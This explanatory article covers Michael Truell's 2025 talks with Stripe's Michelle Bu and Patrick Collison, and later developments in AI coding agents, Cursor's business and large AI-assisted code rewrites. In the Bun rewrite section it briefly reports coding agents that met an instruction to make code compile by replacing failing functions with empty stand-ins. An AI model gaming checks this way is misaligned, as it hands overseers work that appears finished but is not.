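# Michael Truell on AI coding at Stripe Sessions 2025 and in conversation with Patrick Collison

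## The two conversations and the people in them

Michael Truell is an American programmer who co-founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and led it as chief executive. Cursor, released in 2023, is a program for writing and changing code, with AI built into it. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, 67% of Fortune 500 companies were using Cursor and it was producing roughly 150 million lines of code a day for business customers. Truell's position gave him a close view of how working programmers use AI, and a strong commercial reason to be hopeful about it. In 2025 he discussed the present and future of programming in two public conversations, both with people from Stripe, a company whose software lets other businesses take payments.

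Truell's two conversations were separate events, though they are easy to confuse. He appeared in the developer keynote at Stripe Sessions, the company's annual conference, held in San Francisco from 6 to 8 May 2025. His interviewer was Michelle Bu, a principal product architect who had been at Stripe for 12 years and who asks him every question in Stripe's transcript, *Developer keynote* (2025). Cursor published his conversation with Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder and chief executive, on its own podcast on 17 July 2025, with Truell as host. The venture capital firm a16z republished it on 20 February 2026 as The a16z Show's *Patrick Collison on Stripe’s Early Choices, Smalltalk, and What Comes After Coding* (2026). Collison did speak at Sessions, but the first-day programme in Stripe's *Explore the agenda* (2025) lists him with his brother John and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. There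 is no known record of a talk there between him and Truell.

Both conversations assume familiarity with some technical terms. A codebase is all the source code of a piece of software, which at a large company can run to tens of millions of lines. Autocomplete predicts the programmer's next edits and suggests them; Cursor calls its version Tab. A coding agent works more independently. It takes a task described in ordinary language, reads, writes and runs code in many steps, and returns a result. The result is often a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the codebase. Context is the code and other text available to an AI model while it works. Most companies' private code isn't in a model's training data, so a tool such as Cursor has to find and supply the relevant files, and a poor choice of files tends to produce a poor answer.

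### The interview at Stripe Sessions

The developer keynote was mainly a product presentation, and Truell appeared late in it. Bu opened by describing how her colleagues used language models to help review changes to Stripe's API, the set of commands other companies' programs use to access its services. Two other Stripe employees, Tanya Boiteau and David Richardson, then showed new features. Bu had told the audience that AI amplifies human judgement rather than replacing it, and much of what Truell later said was consistent with that message.

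She first asked whether Truell wrote the emails that Cursor's users receive in his name. He had once written them himself, and by then they were a template, but no AI had drafted them. She then asked how much AI would change the software industry over three years. Truell expected something near the "completely change" end of her scale, though not through a chatbot that writes all the code, and he suggested that programming languages themselves would change. They went on to discuss the kinds of edit a machine can predict, how Cursor hires engineers, and the mistakes people make when they first use AI tools, chiefly asking for too much at once. He also talked about ideas that had sounded good inside Cursor but that its own engineers then declined to use.

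When asked about surprising uses of Cursor, Truell described a project by one of the company's designers, who had earlier worked on Stripe's checkout page. The designer had built a working imitation of the 1984 Macintosh operating system that ran in a web browser, writing very little of the code by hand. It had its own file system and 12 applications, including Minesweeper and an AI coding tool.

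Bu also asked how a company with so many users could keep inventing. Truell's answer was to set a very small group apart from everyone else. His example was GitHub Copilot, by his account the first AI coding product to reach the market. As he understood the story, GitHub's leadership asked a small team of engineers to make GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, useful to developers, and then left them alone. The team first tried to automate pull requests from start to finish, and also looked at finding bugs. It took them about a year to arrive at a feature that suggests the next few characters. If Truell had the history right, the team set out to build something roughly as ambitious as today's coding agents and shipped something far smaller, presumably because the models of the time couldn't do more.

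Near the end he said he was looking forward to agents that work in the background for hours, better handling of very large codebases, and an AI that runs its own code and reacts to the result. The last question was about the most fun he had had programming, and Truell chose Halite, a series of programming competitions he had created with friends, which ran for four years and drew tens of thousands of players. Programs that play chess or Go, he said, mostly search a tree of possible future moves. Halite's designers made the number of possible moves too large to search this way, so entrants had to think up a strategy for their programs instead.

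### The podcast with Patrick Collison

On the podcast the roles are reversed, and Truell asks most of the questions. Much of the 53-minute episode is about Collison's history as a programmer, the engineering of Stripe, and his views on economics and science.

The episode opens with Collison's first start-up, which he wrote in Smalltalk, a language from the 1970s that few companies use. He liked it because a programmer could stop a running program at the point of an error, correct the code and resume. Truell also asks about a chatbot Collison built in his youth for the messaging service MSN Messenger. It guessed the next word from statistics of its own earlier chats, and some people talked with it at length without suspecting it was a machine. Collison complains throughout the episode that programmers lost something when code editors became separate from the running program. He would like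 an editor that shows, beside each line, how that line behaves in real use.

At this point Collison starts asking the questions. He asks whether Cursor will build such an environment, and whether code will still be the main thing on a programmer's screen in five years. Truell thinks it might well be something else. Within about five minutes, he gives three long answers on agents that work in the background, what could replace today's programming languages, and the burden of old code. These answers contain most of his forecasts in the podcast. The Sessions interview is therefore the fuller source for his views, though the podcast is better for learning how a large customer saw them.

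The middle of the episode is about Stripe. Collison and his brother chose the database MongoDB and the programming language Ruby while sitting on a couch, and 15 years later the company still depended on both, though it had rewritten some services in Java for speed. Making MongoDB reliable enough took a great deal of engineering, which Collison says got downtime for Stripe's most critical services down to 44 seconds in a year. If he were starting again, he would spend more time designing the API and the data behind it, because he now believes these shape a company's organisation and even its strategy. Stripe had been redesigning some of its core abstractions since 2022, and making the new ones work alongside everything customers had already built on the old ones was much harder than defining them. Little of this discussion is directly about AI, but it shows that Stripe needed an AI coding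 tool in 2025 to do more than write new code quickly, because its hard problems lay in changing a large old system without breaking it.

In the last third, Collison says he uses AI often for factual questions, seldom for prose, and for code mostly through Cursor. The two discuss whether economic statistics show any effect of AI, and whether the world still needs "progress studies", the study of how scientific and economic progress comes about. Collison thinks the need has grown, because he doubts that AI will solve every problem by itself. He also talks about Arc, a biomedical research organisation he helped to found, which is training AI models on DNA in the hope of understanding diseases with many causes. Truell closes by asking what Stripe would like Cursor to build. Collison asks for information about how code behaves when it runs, automatic tidying of existing code, and some way of helping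 the world make better software as well as more of it.

Stripe published an edited transcript of the Sessions interview, but the full text of the podcast comes from speech-recognition software, which labels the speakers with letters, turns Cursor into "Crusher" and "Kersher", and at one point has Collison discussing "GPU growth" where he plainly means GDP. The general sense of each answer is clear, but the exact wording is less certain, so paraphrase is safer than quotation.

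Neither conversation deals with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend, or with the risk of catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, comes up only briefly in each. Truell jokes to Bu that for 48 hours after getting early access to GPT-4, his team thought AGI had arrived. Collison, leading up to a point about economic growth, mentions that the AI company Anthropic takes the idea very seriously. The most closely related theme is human control over software. Truell tells Bu that a person should keep control of a program's logic, and he tells Collison that programmers should understand everything the AI produces for them. In both cases he means a developer's control over a product. None of the three speakers raises the separate question of whether people could restrain a powerful AI system that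 resisted them.

### Who had a stake

Everyone in these conversations was an interested party. Truell was selling Cursor to audiences full of potential buyers, and Stripe was a customer. Bu introduced him by saying that Stripe used Cursor and had seen it multiply the productivity of the teams that adopted it, but she gave no figures. She also said developers valued it for more than vibe coding, which means building software by prompting an AI without reading the code it writes. Later in the keynote, she promoted a connection that let Cursor users call Stripe's services from inside the editor. Collison told Truell that hundreds of Stripe employees used Cursor every day and that the number would soon be in the thousands.

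Collison was also an investor in Anysphere, according to the notice a16z posted with its re-airing (Collison and Truell, 2026), which does not give the date of his investment. One of Cursor's founders had been an intern at Stripe, and the designer of the imitation Macintosh had worked there.

This is a reason to give the praise less weight, though it doesn't make what they said false. The most useful remarks are those that went against the speaker's own interest. Truell warned a room of customers not to hand too much to the AI at once, and said that the best coding tool in a few years would look very different from Cursor. Collison, asked by a company he had backed whether AI was raising productivity across the economy, would not say that it was.

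### Cursor before and after

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Who is Michael Truell?* that Truell grew up in New York and began programming at 11 to make mobile games. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent a summer at Google working on language models, and later dropped out. His co-founders, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, were fellow students. They admired Copilot but thought AI coding was too crowded to enter, so they first worked on an assistant for mechanical engineers. About six months later, when their early ideas weren't working, they switched to AI coding.

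Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company's annualised revenue reached $100 million in January 2025 and passed $2 billion in February 2026, and that investors raised its valuation from $2.5 billion to $30 billion within a year. The Sessions interview took place early in this growth. Truell told Bu that Cursor had 55 engineers and millions of users. By June 2026, Fortune put the total staff at more than 300.

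In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion to work with it, and it chose to buy. "Excited to be joining forces with SpaceX to build useful AI," Truell wrote in a post on 16 June (quoted in The National, 2026). Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete, and named access to SpaceX's computing power as the main benefit. Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue from then to the end of September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a pace of more than $4 billion a year.

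The sale also led OpenAI to stop providing its models to Cursor in August. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. According to the jobs site Simplify, Truell replied that those models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Thibault Sottiaux, a manager at OpenAI, objected that traffic is a poor guide to revenue or value.

On 30 November 2026 the product also lost its name, when SpaceX's AI unit announced that Cursor was now Grok Build. That name had first belonged to a separate coding agent that programmers ran from a text terminal, described in xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*. The unit itself was now called SpaceXSI, a change Musk had announced in October after President Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*. Cursor's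 editor, existing agent sessions and other companies' models were supposed to keep working as before, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Cursor wird Grok Build*, and the terminal version now runs on a further development of Cursor's own agent software.

Truell went to SpaceX with the company, but his exact title there is unclear. TIME named him to its TIME100 Next list on 30 September (*Michael Truell*, 2026).

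## What coding tools did well in 2025 and where they failed

At Stripe Sessions, Truell said AI helped programmers in two ways. In one, a tool follows what the programmer is doing and predicts the next few changes, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In the other, the programmer asks for something in words, such as an explanation of code or a small change throughout the codebase. He expected both to become much more powerful, but spent longer on prediction because he thought non-programmers underestimated it.

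His reason was that code, unlike prose, sometimes leaves almost no choice about what comes next. When a change in one part of a program breaks other parts, the programmer has to repair each of them in what he called "one very predictable way". He told Bu that a programmer's next 10 or 15 minutes of work are sometimes entirely predictable. He called this low-entropy work, after the measure of uncertainty in information theory. A function call has to match the function's definition or the program won't work, whereas a writer who changes the opening of an essay may have to revise the ending but can still choose its words.

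### A low-entropy edit, worked through

The following example and its probabilities are invented. An online shop's code includes a function that takes a customer and an amount and emails a receipt. The shop starts selling abroad, so a programmer adds a third input, the currency. Twelve other places in the codebase call this function, and each must now supply a currency. Once the programmer has corrected the first call, a tool can guess most of the rest.

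Entropy measures uncertainty. For a set of possible edits with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the likeliest edit to a call has probability 0.95 and 32 alternatives share the other 0.05 equally. The likeliest edit contributes 0.07 bits and the alternatives 0.47, for a total of about 0.54 bits. If there were instead 32 equally likely edits, which is closer to guessing the next phrase of an essay, the entropy would be 5 bits. A single suggestion would be right 19 times out of 20 in the first case and once in 32 in the second.

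A model that gets 19 out of 20 edits right will still often make a mistake over a series of edits. If errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting 12 edits all right, and only about an 8% chance for a pull request that involves 50. At 99% accuracy per edit, those chances rise to 89% and about 60%, so a fairly small improvement in a model can make a large difference to the length of task it can finish.

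Real errors are often not independent. If the tool wrongly assumes that every sale is in the shop's home currency, all 12 edits may be wrong. Some mistakes are also easier to catch than others. In many languages the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects a call that leaves out the currency. But it would accept a refund receipt that gave the shop's currency instead of the one the customer had paid in. That mistake looks like the 11 correct edits around it, so predictable work still needs checking.

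With Cursor's Tab feature, the programmer can check each suggestion before accepting it. Someone who asks for the whole change at once gets all the errors together, and some of them may result from earlier ones. Tab at first predicted the next few characters, but Truell said that by May 2025 it had moved on to predicting whole edits around the cursor and then sequences of edits across several files.

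### Asking for too much

Truell's own team had overestimated what a model could do in one go. For 48 hours, they thought GPT-4 was AGI. During that time they asked it to write whole pieces of networking code in Rust and Go, and they were very impressed by the results. By his account, they then very quickly ran into the limits of working that way.

He later saw much the same thing happen to some engineers who were new to AI tools. They began by requesting entire pull requests in one step, including large and complicated ones. When the attempts failed, they lost faith in the tools. Truell advised narrowing the task and pointed out that many professionals still relied very heavily on autocomplete. He recommended a middle course, using AI as much as the work allowed. He also hoped to build that lesson into the product, so that users wouldn't have to learn it by failing.

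Some of Cursor's own features also disappointed. The team tried making the search for relevant context slower but more accurate, and found that certain versions weren't worth the extra second or two. It also tried replacing chat with a document that the programmer and the agent would work on together. Bu had asked for something nobody at Cursor used, but in Stripe's transcript Truell said only that specific versions of the document had not been "that useful internally". Both results could change. For example, a two-second delay that irritates someone waiting for the next suggestion hardly matters to an agent that will work for an hour.

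By December 2025, Truell was also warning against vibe coding, another way of asking for too much. *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a conference talk in which he compared it to putting up walls and a roof without knowing what was under the floorboards or how the wiring ran. He said that if the foundations were weak, the building would start to crumble as people added floors.

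The warning was sensible, and it also suited Cursor, which sold itself to professionals as a way to work closely with the code and still hand over whole tasks. Truell was more welcoming to amateurs in Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, a 2026 customer interview. He was pleased that people with no engineering background could build their own internal tools, and he said he built such tools himself every week. The two positions are compatible if the danger depends on how much is later built on the code, since a small tool for one person may never be extended.

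### Hours of work in the background

Truell told Bu that he wanted an agent that could work alone for a couple of hours and come back with "70% of the thing done". Cursor's cloud agents now do this kind of background work on remote computers, but one instruction is often not enough. In Cursor's published usage data for June 2026, about a third of conversations with a single instruction led to a pull request, and users merged 67% of those pull requests. Over four in five conversations with 12 or more turns led to a pull request, and users merged 59% of those. Multiplying these rates suggests that roughly 22% of single-instruction conversations ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of those with 12 or more turns.

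These figures come from a seller, and the comparison is not an experiment. Some of the short conversations were probably questions that never needed a pull request, and people may keep working on tasks that are going well. Still, the pattern is consistent with Truell's advice to work in steps. It doesn't directly test his 70% figure, because a merged pull request may have needed a lot of extra work and an abandoned one may have been nearly finished.

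An outside count, Amplifying's *Cursor*, found a somewhat higher merge rate. This profile, on a site that tracks coding agents, covers 858,450 public pull requests that carried Cursor's name over eight weeks from late August 2026. Developers merged 72.7% of them, but only 7% of the merged ones had any record of a review on GitHub, the site where most public code is kept. In a smaller sample, other people had reviewed 77.8% of the merged changes in projects that belonged to a company or had at least ten "stars" from other users. So much of the unreviewed code is probably in small personal projects. A merge is weak evidence that code works if nobody looked at it.

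Cursor's customers have been giving AI more work during 2026. By Cursor's index, which starts in the first week of January, AI edits per developer have nearly tripled and the size of the median pull request has more than doubled. Use is very uneven, with the top 10% of users accounting for nearly two-thirds of all the text the models process. In the most engaged group, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. In the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely noted a similar gap in a Cursor report, where the median user generated about 700 lines of code a week and a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000. These figures measure activity, and controlled studies of programmers' speed are a better guide to whether that activity helps.

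Truell still speaks of long unattended work as partly a hope. He told Anthropic that models had become able to do much longer tasks over the previous 12 months, and that the trend he was most excited about was agents that could run productively for hours or days. Anthropic supplies models to Cursor and published the interview to promote them, so his caution on this point is stronger evidence than his praise. Agents can now run for as long as he wished in 2025, but they still don't reliably produce a good result from a single request.

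### Agents that run their own code

Truell also wanted an agent that would run its code and react to the result, and such agents now largely exist. In the Anthropic interview he described remote agents that have their own computer and send back a video of what they ran and tested. This testing can make an agent much more reliable over a series of edits. If, in the receipt example, tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent repairs every one they catch, the error rate per edit falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that all 12 edits are right rises from 54% to 94%.

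The rewrite of Bun shows the method on a very large scale. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in a language called Zig, and small mistakes in handling memory kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's model Claude to translate 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days.

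Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents. This guide was fairly similar to the shared document that had disappointed Truell's team. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated a file, two more looked for faults, and another made the corrections. After this trial, he started the full run, which had about 64 agents working at once at its peak.

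Even so, the full run went wrong within about two minutes, because the agents used commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins. In both cases he changed the instructions and let the agents continue. He also told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

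Bun's existing test suite made the result believable. It had about 60,000 tests on Linux, with more than a million individual checks. Because the tests were written in a third language, they could run unchanged on the new version. Two days after the first full run on Bun's servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms. He puts the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

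Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that wasn't yet on sale, so these figures again come from a seller. The programmer Simon Willison found some outside confirmation that the product is real. His own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained the names of 563 Rust files and a Bun version number that wasn't yet on the official release list.

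The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. With 1,448 files, some were almost inevitable: even if each file had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 23%. Most of the faults came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, the Zig code carried out a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that things are as the programmer expects. The Rust version looked equivalent, but Rust leaves that kind of assertion out of finished releases, so the step ran in the debugging version and was missing from the release. As with the wrong currency on a refund, the obvious edit was wrong and the compiler reported no error.

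### Very large codebases

Truell also wanted Cursor to understand very large codebases better, partly because his own team worked in an old one with many millions of lines. Bu said Stripe wanted this too. The evidence of progress is mixed, because the most impressive projects have been unusually well suited to agents.

GitHub, for example, used its own product, Copilot, to rewrite the software that runs the Copilot agent, moving it from the language TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is a first-hand account by an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. According to his figures, as summarised in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the rewrite took about three and a half months, some $120,000 in model fees and roughly three weeks of his own time. He thinks it would once have taken a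 whole team a year or two.

Unlike Sumner, who had replaced everything at once, GitHub's team replaced one component at a time. The work took 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and the team put out 135 releases in the meantime. If a component had a problem, they had a fairly small change to examine. This approach matches Truell's advice to narrow the task, though the project was far bigger than anything he discussed in 2025.

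GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer" and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls that true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programming languages. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Engineers reviewed and tested the work, so it isn't vibe coding. It is harder to say whether it leaves a person in control of the software's logic, as Truell told Bu he wanted, because nobody read parts of the code.

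Engineer's Codex argues convincingly that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as the specification. When it is unclear what the new code should do, an agent can read the old code or run it. A team building something new has to decide as it goes what the software should do.

Cleaning up old code can be even more predictable. Uber's engineers put new features behind flags, switches in the code that turn a feature on or off, and many flags stay in the code long after they're needed. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes a system that has removed over 16,000 of these flags and more than a million lines. It combines AI agents with fixed rules for transforming code. Removing a dead flag is close to a pure low-entropy edit, but each change still goes through a separate automatic check and then a review by the team that owns the code. This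 is somewhat better evidence than the two rewrites because Uber uses coding agents but doesn't sell them.

Changing what an old system does is harder, and that was closer to Stripe's problem. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) discusses codebases where the code no longer fully describes how the system behaves. Some of the knowledge is in people's heads, and other teams have come to depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Osmani, who likes coding with agents, warns that without supervision they can produce something that "works" but has the wrong design and fragile tests. Better file search would not be enough to prevent this, because some of the information the agent needs isn't in the files.

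## What might replace writing code by hand

Truell described to Bu a new kind of programming language that would be higher-level and "a little bit less formal", according to Stripe's transcript, with a language model acting as a type of compiler or interpreter. He offered this as an alternative to the "disembodied chatbot" that others expected to write all their code. He said people would still be designing the logic of software many years from now, and would lose only the less enjoyable parts of the job.

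A processor can carry out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another point in the program if a result is zero. Programmers write in a language closer to how they think, and a compiler translates it into these simple instructions, often reordering them so that they run faster. An interpreter does a similar job piece by piece while the program is running. Higher-level languages let programmers leave more decisions to the machine. For example, someone who asks Python to sort a list doesn't choose the sorting method or decide where in memory each item goes. Truell wanted to go further, with programs that state more of what a person wants and less of how to do it.

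Bu asked whether programming would then become more like writing. Truell thought some differences would always remain, and named features of code that he would keep. These included syntax highlighting, which colours the different parts of a program, and linting, which automatically checks for likely mistakes and bad style. He also wanted programmers to keep naming pieces of logic and reusing them in many places. He didn't explain why, but the online shop from the earlier example shows the benefit. If 12 parts of the shop use the same function for receipts, a programmer can update them all by changing that function, instead of finding and rewording 12 slightly different prose descriptions. So Truell was describing a notation that is less strict than Python but keeps some of its structure.

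When Collison asked whether code would still be the main thing on his screen in five years, Truell separated a program's logic from its appearance, according to the transcript from The a16z Show. For the logic, he repeated his forecast about languages and added that the result wouldn't necessarily look like a Google Doc. For the appearance, he suggested direct manipulation, such as dragging a button to a new place and having the tool change the code to match. He called these ideas far-flung and experimental, and he wasn't sure that Cursor would be the company to build any of them.

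He also gave a good reason to expect slow progress. Programmers don't like learning many languages, and companies have years of logic written in the ones they already use. The rewrite of Bun suggests that moving existing code to a new language is now easier, at least for software with a very good test suite.

### The environment Collison missed

Collison cared more about the tools around the programming language than about the language itself. Programmers usually edit code in one place, run it in another and inspect it with separate tools. If a web request fails, they may add lines that record what the program is doing, rerun it, narrow down the fault and release a corrected version. Collison said this could take an hour.

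In Smalltalk, he could repair the request while it was still in progress. He could look through the chain of function calls that led to the error, find the variable with the wrong value, fix it and resume from an earlier call. The original request then finished normally.

Lisp machines, computers from the 1970s and 1980s built to run the language Lisp, offered a similar environment. Collison still used Mathematica, a program for technical computing, partly because it kept some of these qualities. He admitted that its advantage had shrunk now that other editors let him prompt an AI. He wanted to point at a line of code and see how fast it ran and what errors it had caused, or point at a variable and see its most common values in production, the live system that customers use.

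Truell was less keen on replacing code with pictures. He admired the designer Bret Victor, who has promoted visual ways of working with software, but thought they suited only some domains. Collison couldn't think of a useful picture for various parts of Stripe. Direct manipulation has the same problem. It could work well for the layout of a checkout page, but the rules for who gets a refund have no obvious visual form to manipulate.

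Collison made three requests of Cursor, and this production data was the first. The second was automatic refactoring, which means reorganising code, without altering what it does, so that it is easier to change. Programmers could write slightly ungainly code by day, and an AI could tidy it overnight. He connected this with the only computer science class he ever took, in which every assignment was to modify an existing system. Finally, he asked for help making the best software better, because he worried that AI would mostly produce more bad software. He didn't know what Cursor could do about that.

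Cursor's engineers now have something close to the production data, but agents read it for them. In *Cursor's Third Era*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, they describe an internal command for finding out why a cloud agent failed. It sends several other agents to search the logs in Datadog, a monitoring service. This may find the fault sooner than Collison's display would, but it probably gives the programmer less of a feel for how the code behaves.

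Automated code cleanup has also progressed. Uber has used it to remove dead flags, and Truell told Anthropic that customers were using agents to upgrade the outside code their programs depend on and to patch security flaws. These are mostly routine repairs, whereas Collison wanted a better architecture that would make future changes to Stripe easier.

### How far a language model can act as a compiler

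A compiler works from a fixed definition of what each statement in the language means. Two compilers may produce different instructions from the same program, but the results should behave the same way, except in cases the language leaves undefined. This is why programmers seldom read a compiler's output. English has no such definition, so "Email the customer a receipt in their currency" could mean the currency they paid in, the one used where they live, or the one they picked on the website. A model may generate code for one of these meanings the first time and for another the next.

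Suppose a description leaves ten choices like this open, each with two readings, and a model independently picks the intended one 95% of the time. It has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right. If the model builds the program again, the two versions have a 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, chance of agreeing on any one choice, but only about a 37% chance of agreeing on all ten. Real models are probably more consistent, because they tend to pick the same reading each time. But even if a model always produced the same program from the same description, a small edit to the description or a newer model could still change a choice that the programmer never knew existed.

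The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic case against programming in ordinary language in the late 1970s. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* disputes the assumption that people have less to do when the machine does more of the work. Communication is also work, it argues, and a badly chosen interface can add to the burden on both sides. Formal symbols follow a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense. Dijkstra thought ordinary language feels natural because it lets people make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that if computers had only ever accepted ordinary language, computer scientists would have spent most of their time finding a way back to a formal system.

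Dijkstra also suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use, but that suspicion is now out of date. Models can fill in gaps, which Truell, in the Anthropic interview, said computers never could. This has a drawback that Dijkstra would have recognised. If a programmer forgets to supply the currency, a compiler can stop with an error message, whereas a model may simply fill one in.

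The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez revived Dijkstra's argument in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). She examined the written specification from which OpenAI invited people to rebuild Symphony, its program for managing coding agents. She found that it contained database fields, formulas and whole algorithms in near-code, much as Dijkstra would have predicted. When she asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs, and even after fixes it made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program. This is one trial in a fairly uncommon language, but it shows that a long specification can still leave out something essential.

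Smaller specifications have done better. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, started with a 926-word description of a simple coding agent, which Claude Code turned into a working Python program without manual edits. Monperrus then gave the same description to the new program, which built another version of itself. He checked both by hand, and warns that the method works only with recent models and may not extend to specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. Drew Breunig released a software library that consists of a specification and tests, with no code. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) describes its five functions, which turn times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". He has had versions generated in seven languages.

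Tests remove some ambiguity by fixing the right answer for particular inputs. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, go further and remove it for every input. In their experimental language the programmer writes only constraints. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and q(x, a) means that output a satisfies the constraints for x, then the model has to prove that

pre(x) ∧ q(x, a) ∧ q(x, b) ⇒ a = b

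If two outputs satisfy the constraints, they must be identical. The model also has to prove that at least one such output exists, so a contradictory specification fails.

Their simplest example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its two constraints are that the answer must be in the list and that no number in the list may be larger. For the list 3, 8, 5, the first constraint alone would allow any of the three numbers, and the second alone would allow 8 or any larger number. Together they allow only 8. The language model writes the code and the proofs that it meets the constraints, and a separate program called a verifier checks them. If the check fails, the model tries again. Because the constraints determine every output, nobody needs to read the code, and the model can rewrite it from scratch at any time.

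In Djinnlang, a language model acts as part of a compiler, and the programmer states what the program should do but not how. But Djinnlang achieves this by being more formal than most programming languages, the opposite of what Truell expected. It also doesn't check whether the programmer asked for the right thing. If someone specifies that refund receipts should use the shop's currency, the verifier will approve a program that sends every customer a receipt in the wrong currency. The constraints also determine the answer without limiting how long the program takes to find it.

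A language between English and Djinnlang may be possible. Monperrus suggests giving a specification to two engineers or two models and treating any difference in the results as a sign of ambiguity. A less formal language could produce its error messages this way, by building a program twice and asking the programmer about each difference. But in the example of ten open choices, this would miss most of the ambiguities, because two versions would differ on any given choice less than 10% of the time.

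### The "third era"

In late February 2026, Truell announced a "third era" of software development in a post. gu-log's *Cursor's CEO Says It Out Loud* (2026) quotes much of it. The first era was Tab, and the second was agents that worked on the programmer's own computer and needed close attention. In the third, cloud agents work for hours on their own machines and return logs, videos and live previews. Truell wrote that Cursor was now about helping developers "build the factory that creates their software".

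According to Truell, Cursor had 2.5 Tab users for every agent user in March 2025 and two agent users for every Tab user a year later, while agent usage grew 15-fold. If that growth refers to the number of users, the number of Tab users must have tripled, and agents would have overtaken autocomplete without replacing it. If it refers to the amount of work agents did, the number of Tab users may have fallen.

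Truell also reported that cloud agents had created 35% of the pull requests merged at Cursor, and predicted that such agents would do the vast majority of development work within a year. He admitted that the tools weren't ready. One programmer can work around a test that fails at random, but the same test can interrupt every agent in a large fleet.

The 35% comes from the company that makes the agents, where adoption should be unusually high. It also counts pull requests, which can range from a one-word correction to a large feature. According to 0dev's *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated*, a short post on an anonymous site, Cursor later put the share at 56%, up from 10% in December. If so, most of Cursor's own pull requests now begin with a cloud agent. That is a weaker claim than the prediction, which was about development work in general and has until February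 2027 to come true.

The answer to Collison's question came much sooner than five years. In April 2026, Truell and Asif's *Meet the new Cursor* introduced an interface centred on agents, which are listed down the side of the screen. Programmers can open the code when they want to look more closely, but for people who work this way, it is no longer the main thing on the screen.

However, what replaced writing code by hand differs from what Truell described in 2025. He had told Collison that using AI would become less like delegating to a human helper and more like using an advanced compiler. In 2026 he told Anthropic that building software was starting to feel like working with a human colleague. Programmers using a compiler keep the high-level text, edit it and build from it again, so they can throw away the output. Those using an agent usually keep the code instead, and the request that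 produced it matters little once the work is done. The agents in the Bun and GitHub rewrites were writing Rust, an existing formal language.

The 2025 forecast is most fairly described as postponed. In the same conversation, just before he turned to compilers, Truell talked about agents working in the background, so he already expected both. Some teams have moved closer to the compiler model. Monperrus cites an OpenAI group that produced about a million lines of code with its Codex agent and treats its written documents, rather than the code, as the reference.

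His doubts about the chatbot have held up less well. According to the February post, the developers who have gone furthest with agents have them write nearly 100% of their code. He could fairly reply that those agents run and test their work, and that people still divide up the tasks and judge the results. But this way of working is much closer to what he rejected on stage than to a new kind of programming language.

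### Understanding what the AI produces

Truell told Collison that programmers should have control over everything and understand everything the AI was producing. These are separate aims, since people who use an ordinary compiler control what their program does without understanding the machine instructions. They can do this because they can rely on the translation. Djinnlang offers similar assurance through proof. An agent working from an English request offers no such assurance, so someone has to read the code or check it another way.

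Cursor's engineers told Latent Space that reviewing code had become a bottleneck. They usually start by watching the agent's video of the result, which helps, but they said it doesn't replace review. One engineer described asking for a toggle and getting a checkbox, a mistake that is easy to see in a video. She also works out a detailed plan with the agent before it starts, to leave less open to interpretation. Her colleague described giving the same request to four models and choosing among four 20-second videos, because nobody wanted to read four sets of 700 changed lines.

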